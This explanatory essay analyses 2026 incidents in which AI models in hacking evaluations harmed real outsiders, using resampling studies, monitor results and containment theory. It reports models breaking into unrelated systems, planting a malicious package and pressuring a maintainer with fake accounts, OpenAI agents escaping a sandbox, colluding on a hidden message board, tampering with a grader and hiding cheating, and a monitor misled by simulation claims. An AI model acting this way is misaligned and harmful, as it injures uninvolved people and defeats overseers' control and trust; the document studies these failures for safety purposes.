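- *An internal research model* lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine, decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising a real company.
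- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it broke into somebody else's machine and read one person's private information.

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that any model had hidden its actions, worked with other models or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

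### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, which this report counts as part of the scaffold. On this account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic had told them there was no internet, such exercises often include realistic details, and their task was to attack things. If so, the models were aligned but mistaken, like Christiano's AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped by itself.

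A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models. The full assessment in September identified two faults in the models, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (continuing with a task even though this could cause harm). Anthropic also said that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied only on Claude's own statements.

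The two verdicts differ mainly over why Mythos 5 falsely believed it was in a simulation. If it read the evidence fairly, most of the blame belongs to whoever misinformed it. If it adopted the belief because doing so let it continue the task, it might have found another justification even with corrected instructions.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 remarked that PyPI's registration page seemed to be on the real internet. One action later, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It had poor grounds for this conclusion. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the genuine security certificates it saw, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

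Anthropic showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without context. The fresh copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. The fresh copies had not been told that the environment was a simulation, which weakens the comparison. A fair-minded person given that assurance would also need more evidence before deciding that the systems were real.

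As evidence accumulated that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the recording at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Mythos 5 acknowledged it in almost 90 per cent of answers soon after committing to the upload, in about 15 per cent by action 250, and in almost none by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

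Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not see (27 per cent of the time) than when it was asked normally (13 per cent). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak evidence of unspoken doubt, but they can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic does not treat their results as decisive.

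The research model's good behaviour was also unreliable. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

### The same model with different evidence

That re-run used *resampling*, running a model again from a chosen point in a recorded session, often after editing what it sees. Because the weights stay the same, resampling can show whether the model would have acted differently in other surroundings.

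According to the July explanation, Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated. If so, signs that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling with such signs, including real certificate information, inserted at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. In about 88 per cent of re-runs, up from about 11 per cent, Mythos 5 then said that the target might be real. The share of re-runs in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45 per cent. In one re-run, it remarked that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and still carried on.

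A model can say that something may be real without believing that it is, so Anthropic also inserted a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. After that, the model did not continue with the original upload in any of the re-runs, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Mythos 5 therefore did respond to being told that its surroundings were real, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, when a substantial chance of harming a stranger should have been enough.

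Anthropic also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how recently the model had seen it.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Re-runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction. If the instruction's effect keeps fading as more turns follow it, a rule stated only at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may do little by the end.

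Mythos 5 was even harder to stop in another incident, in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time, internet access was intentional. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test.

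In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the model from just before this attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. Long-running models periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was live. Once about four were added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every re-run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 re-runs.

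Some of those edits were about as explicit as the line that had worked for Anthropic. The results might have differed because Anthropic's line appeared in the latest tool output, whereas the institute's edits were in a summary of earlier work.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It said the company it was attacking was real 89 per cent of the time, but when asked whether it was authorised to enter the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, usually because it assumed the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. When Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, the model always acknowledged that its actions were not allowed. The table shows how often it acted against the company's systems after different edits.

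| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass logins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The model already believed the company was real, so more evidence of this unsurprisingly made little difference. Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. People writing instructions for such a test therefore cannot rely on one kind of warning for every model.

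Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that if the environment had failed, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. In every re-run, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to give up, but its exit command was broken. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented both incidents without any change to the models.

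### Other models in the same exercises

Anthropic also had different models take over the recorded sessions at key moments. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23 per cent of re-runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 85 per cent, and Opus 5 in all of them. But at a key moment in the research model's session, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85 per cent of the time. The replacement models were continuing another model's work and took only one turn, so the results may not show what they would have done if they had started the task themselves.

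To find out, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only way to find the flag was to leave the permitted area, and ran each model from the start. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived someone or broke into an outsider's system. It also gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox (a closed test environment). Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 hacking scenarios of their own and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A dash in the table means they did not report a result for that model.

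| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's hacking exercise | Tried to deliver malicious code in UK AISI's scenarios | Tried to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | – | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | – | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | – | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | – | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | 0% |

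Two organisations using separate scenarios found Mythos 5 far more prone than the other Claude models to harm outsiders during a hacking exercise. Because the models received the same kinds of task, this difference is good evidence for the weak form of the model-centric reply.

It is less clear that models are steadily improving. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's hacking exercise, but they caused severe harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a trend. The programming tasks do show a fairly consistent decline. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest figure in that column, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox.

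The newest models also look more dangerous in one hacking column than in the other, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke them. Anthropic's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often such harm would occur in practice.

A more basic difficulty with simulations is that models may recognise them. Every time a model caused severe harm in Anthropic's exercise, it had correctly said that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. The newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that UK AISI's scenarios were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models behaved better because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. Giving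 two models the same scenario does not fully control for their surroundings if only one behaves as though it is being watched.

A low score can have other causes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it gave up on an attack, its main reasons were practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task, so it might have gone further in an easier scenario. The later GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, though it usually stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

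### Isolation, or a more careful model

Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is hard to dispute, because the models used a connection that was already open. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the strong form of the model-centric reply, which predicts that a capable enough model will get out of a sealed environment. Models might still have tried to escape if the exercises had been isolated, since Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59 per cent of the simulated programming runs.

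A more careful model might also have prevented the worst incident, and there is specific evidence that Anthropic could have trained one. It had made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on those tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the other version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

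Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a point halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, with a wider range of such tasks, and scored the result for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The model averaged about 5.2 at the halfway point, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8. The experiment measured reasoning in simulations, so it cannot show that the retrained model would have left PyPI alone. Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the bias, but it suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

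Safeguards around the model could also have stopped the attacks, but the model affected how well they worked. One of Anthropic's monitors checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat them as harmless. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. This gives limited support to the strong form of the reply, since a fault in the model disabled a safeguard, apparently unintentionally, but changing the safeguard largely fixed the problem.

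Another safeguard checks each action before it takes effect. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's during its attack. The research model's session looked more like a normal exercise, and the safeguard would have blocked only 7 per cent of its actions. In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once blocked, but Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route.

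Anthropic's remedies cover both the test setup and the model. By default, hacking tests now have to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the tester verifies this beforehand. A monitor ends the run if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Testers also have to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because models tend to look for one elsewhere when there is none.

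Instructions must now include a rule about what is in scope. In the incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they did not have internet access. Because they did have access, this statement gave them a reason to treat whatever they reached as simulated. Anthropic now tells models not to access the internet, a rule that still applies if the test is misconfigured. It is also expanding the models' training on impossible tasks and has added exercises like these to its pre-release tests.

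UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the institute's own case. It says that test environments must prevent harm even when a model behaves unexpectedly, but it also treats the model's alignment as a contributing cause worth investigating. Models increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision, and outside a test they often need internet access for this work.

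### How far outsiders have checked the findings

Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models and instructions were involved. Anthropic did publish the Mythos 5 transcript, and its September verdict was less favourable to its models than its July one. There is also some outside confirmation that the attack took place, as *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, reports that someone outside the company had independently identified the malicious package.

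The percentages need more caution than the basic facts. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check them all by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides similarly. The re-runs also began partway through sessions that sometimes already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged the models to continue. UK AISI's work is the best independent support for the findings about Mythos 5, but it concerns a different incident, and the institute had its own reasons to care how people explained that incident.

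METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information with Anthropic's permission. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a wider arrangement that gave METR's researchers access to internal systems. METR does not seem to have published its findings on the incidents. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a more limited review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

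## OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep offline made their own internet connection and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Claude models that attacked real companies used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. The OpenAI case is a better test of the strong form of the model-centric reply because its agents got through a barrier.

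### What the isolation was meant to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a very difficult set of capture-the-flag tasks, to measure how well several of its models could hack. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, each agent worked in a sandbox that controlled what code it could run and whether its actions could affect the outside world. OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and intended agents on separate tasks to work independently. It had tested the sandbox and believed it worked.

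The test environment had one opening. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it both to leave messages for one another and to get online.

Agents in training had been doing this since May. One OpenAI team noticed some of it late that month, but the people who led the security response in July did not know about the message board. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

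On 11 and 12 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. The agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back online.

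### Why hundreds of agents joined in

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Of these agents, 700 later joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

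According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the ExploitGym grader worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task, but some had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the grader also checked how an agent got its answer. Other agents joined the attack to get solutions to particular tasks, or credentials that the group could share.

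The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found the answer, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. Their behavior resembles the reward seeking in o3 more than a plan to escape human control. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to hide evidence of cheating from the automated grader.

The choice of tasks made the problem worse. The 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Training probably contributed too, since OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common during a training run for the main model, and that the run rewarded some of these attempts. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out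 of legitimate training in which agents work as a team.

The agents also influenced each other, so the other 1,200 were part of any one agent's surroundings. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, which it took for authorisation. Others left, and one of them wrote that the break-in was "clearly unethical". Copies of a model on the same kind of task therefore behaved quite differently, partly depending on what they had read.

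Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators also could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers, according to a passage of their report quoted in the comments on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. They could not re-run the model from key moments with edited evidence, a test Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.

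This leaves the first counterfactual question, about another model in the same surroundings, largely open. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Whether Sol behaved better than the other model depends on how many of the runs used it. If Sol ran in only 5 per cent of them, it behaved no better.

### When a model can change its surroundings

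The formula B = f(M, S, C) treats the scaffold as something that people choose. In July, the agents altered it. Let S_built be the scaffold that engineers put in place and S_actual be what surrounds the model once it has acted. Then

S_actual = h(M, S_built, C), and B = f(M, S_actual, C)

where h stands for whatever the model does to its scaffold during a run. A weak model leaves the scaffold alone, so S_actual is the same as S_built. A model that can open a connection to the internet ends up in a scaffold that has one. Developers control only S_built, so when they put a new model into an old sandbox, they may get surroundings that they have never tested. A design that safely held one model need not hold the next.

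This argument from capability seems right as far as it goes, but it is weaker than the strong form of the model-centric reply. It shows that any particular barrier might fail against some future model. The strong form is the claim that some future model will defeat every barrier people could build. Even if each barrier would fail against some model, there may be no single model that can defeat them all. Developers can also change the barriers whenever a better model arrives, provided they know in time that they need to.

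It is hard to know in time that agents can escape a sandbox, partly because a test with few agents can miss a risk that becomes large with many. Suppose that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure) and that their attempts are independent. In a test with 20 agents, there is a 98 per cent chance that none gets out. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, the others can then use the same way out.

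The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes its motives. Capability control includes "boxing", or confining the AI, and "tripwires", which shut it down at signs of danger. OpenAI's sandbox was a box, and the tripwires that might have helped were not running. Bostrom thought capability control could be at best a temporary help, because people would have to get the AI's motives right unless they meant to keep it boxed forever.

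Motivation selection and capability control can each involve work on the model or on its surroundings.

| | By changing the model | By changing the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what it can do | Leave hazardous biology out of its training | Cut off its internet access |
| Shape what it tries to do | Reward it for stopping when a task is impossible | Give it ChatGPT's usual instructions |

The bottom right cell matters because of a test OpenAI built after the incident, which measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. It did not publish rates for each model, so it is hard to know how typical this is. Still, the result suggests that the answer to the other counterfactual question, about the same model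 in other surroundings, is yes. It also suggests that surroundings can make break-outs less likely without blocking them. The agents had shown that they could get past barriers, but with different instructions they might seldom have tried.

### How quickly the ability grew

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks show how fast security barriers can become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest network, which has hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised this network, but both Astra models did so without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

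OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to Sol. Scale is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but a sandbox designed in July for models of that size would have had to contain models that were much better at hacking before the end of the year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives Astra's likely hacking ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, separate from the July incident. By September the company had rated Astra "Critical". *Path to Astra* explains this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

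The institute's test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The testers also wanted the models to attack the network, so the test is evidence of the models' ability to break through it but not of whether they would do the same unprompted.

### A bad barrier, or a bad idea?

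A supporter of the sociotechnical claim can reply that the July sandbox was poor. It contained a service with a connection to the internet, and staff had missed warnings for weeks. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one. But even a much less sensitive monitor might have flagged hundreds of agents discussing a swarm.

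The later defences also had gaps. On 20 September, an agent in training found one and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate.

I don't think these incidents simply repeated July's, though. The red-team agents were doing what OpenAI had asked, so that it could close the gaps they found. In the September case, the monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A brief, monitored breach is much better than one that goes unwatched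 for eleven days.

Another reply is that the ability to break out does no harm without the inclination to do so. The agents that walked away from the message board and the hundredfold effect of ordinary instructions both suggest that inclination matters a great deal. But accepting this reply means accepting much of the model-centric view. If safety depends on the model not being inclined to break out, it rests on the trustworthiness argument from McDermid and colleagues' safety cases, which is mostly about the model, even if good instructions can help.

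The inclination to break in also has to be very low when there are many agents. If one run in 100 would lead to a break-in, a hundredfold improvement reduces that to one in 10,000. A company that starts 30,000 runs can still expect about three break-ins.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world around it. That power depends largely on what people let the AI do. Organisations can withhold it from a very capable system, and usually want to see the system perform well on less important work first. Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary precautions, such as giving a system only the access its task requires.

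Much of the July incident fits this well. OpenAI gave the agents a shared service and enormous computing budgets, and removed the usual safeguards. With smaller budgets the attack might not have happened, since the agents that drove it used an unusually large amount of reasoning. But the agents took access to Hugging Face's servers without being granted it, and then took administrator access to part of OpenAI's network. Skill at hacking includes the ability to turn a little power into more. The distinction between capability and power is still useful, but an organisation that relies on it has to be able to enforce its own limits, which gets harder as capability grows.

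### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them in detail. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company's reasons are the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

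OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts output if the system itself fails. It works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs. Unlike the switch in the off-switch game, it doesn't need the model's agreement, but a person or monitor must first detect the problem.

A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before its public release. This is a sensible response to the argument from capability, because if S_actual depends on M, approval of a scaffold should expire when the model changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement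 learning run. It describes full safety cases as something to build towards, so nobody can rely on them as a safeguard yet.

OpenAI relies on different defences as a model gets closer to public release. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and programs that block dangerous requests.

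OpenAI also now rewards models more often in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could have released it with tighter monitoring and fewer permissions, but evidently did not consider that enough.

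### Has anyone shown that no design can hold?

OpenAI strengthened its containment and rejected a model within a few months, acting as though neither good containment nor a good model would be enough alone. This is evidence of what the company believes, and perhaps of the pressure it was under after the break-in, but a company can be wrong about what its safeguards need. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also combined the two approaches. Shelving the model did not improve its motives, but OpenAI used evidence about the model to decide what access to give it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

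The strong claim that no surrounding design can override a capable model remains unproven. The agents in July escaped one sandbox with a known opening, during tests that nobody was properly monitoring. Showing that containment fails in general would require a model to escape an environment with live monitoring and no shared services, do serious damage before anyone could stop it, and keep doing so after engineers had fixed each flaw. The September leak, which OpenAI caught within minutes, falls well short of that.

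However, the claim is more plausible than it was before July, because the agents found a new way out after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and OpenAI's own models later got through defences designed with the incident in mind. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the environments most likely to contain a very capable model are ones where it can't do much useful work. A model with no outside connections is fairly safe, but it is of little use to a company that wants it to write and run code. OpenAI can keep a model offline during training, but has to connect it to other systems before anyone can use it for most of the work it was built to do. After that, safety depends more on what the model tries to do.
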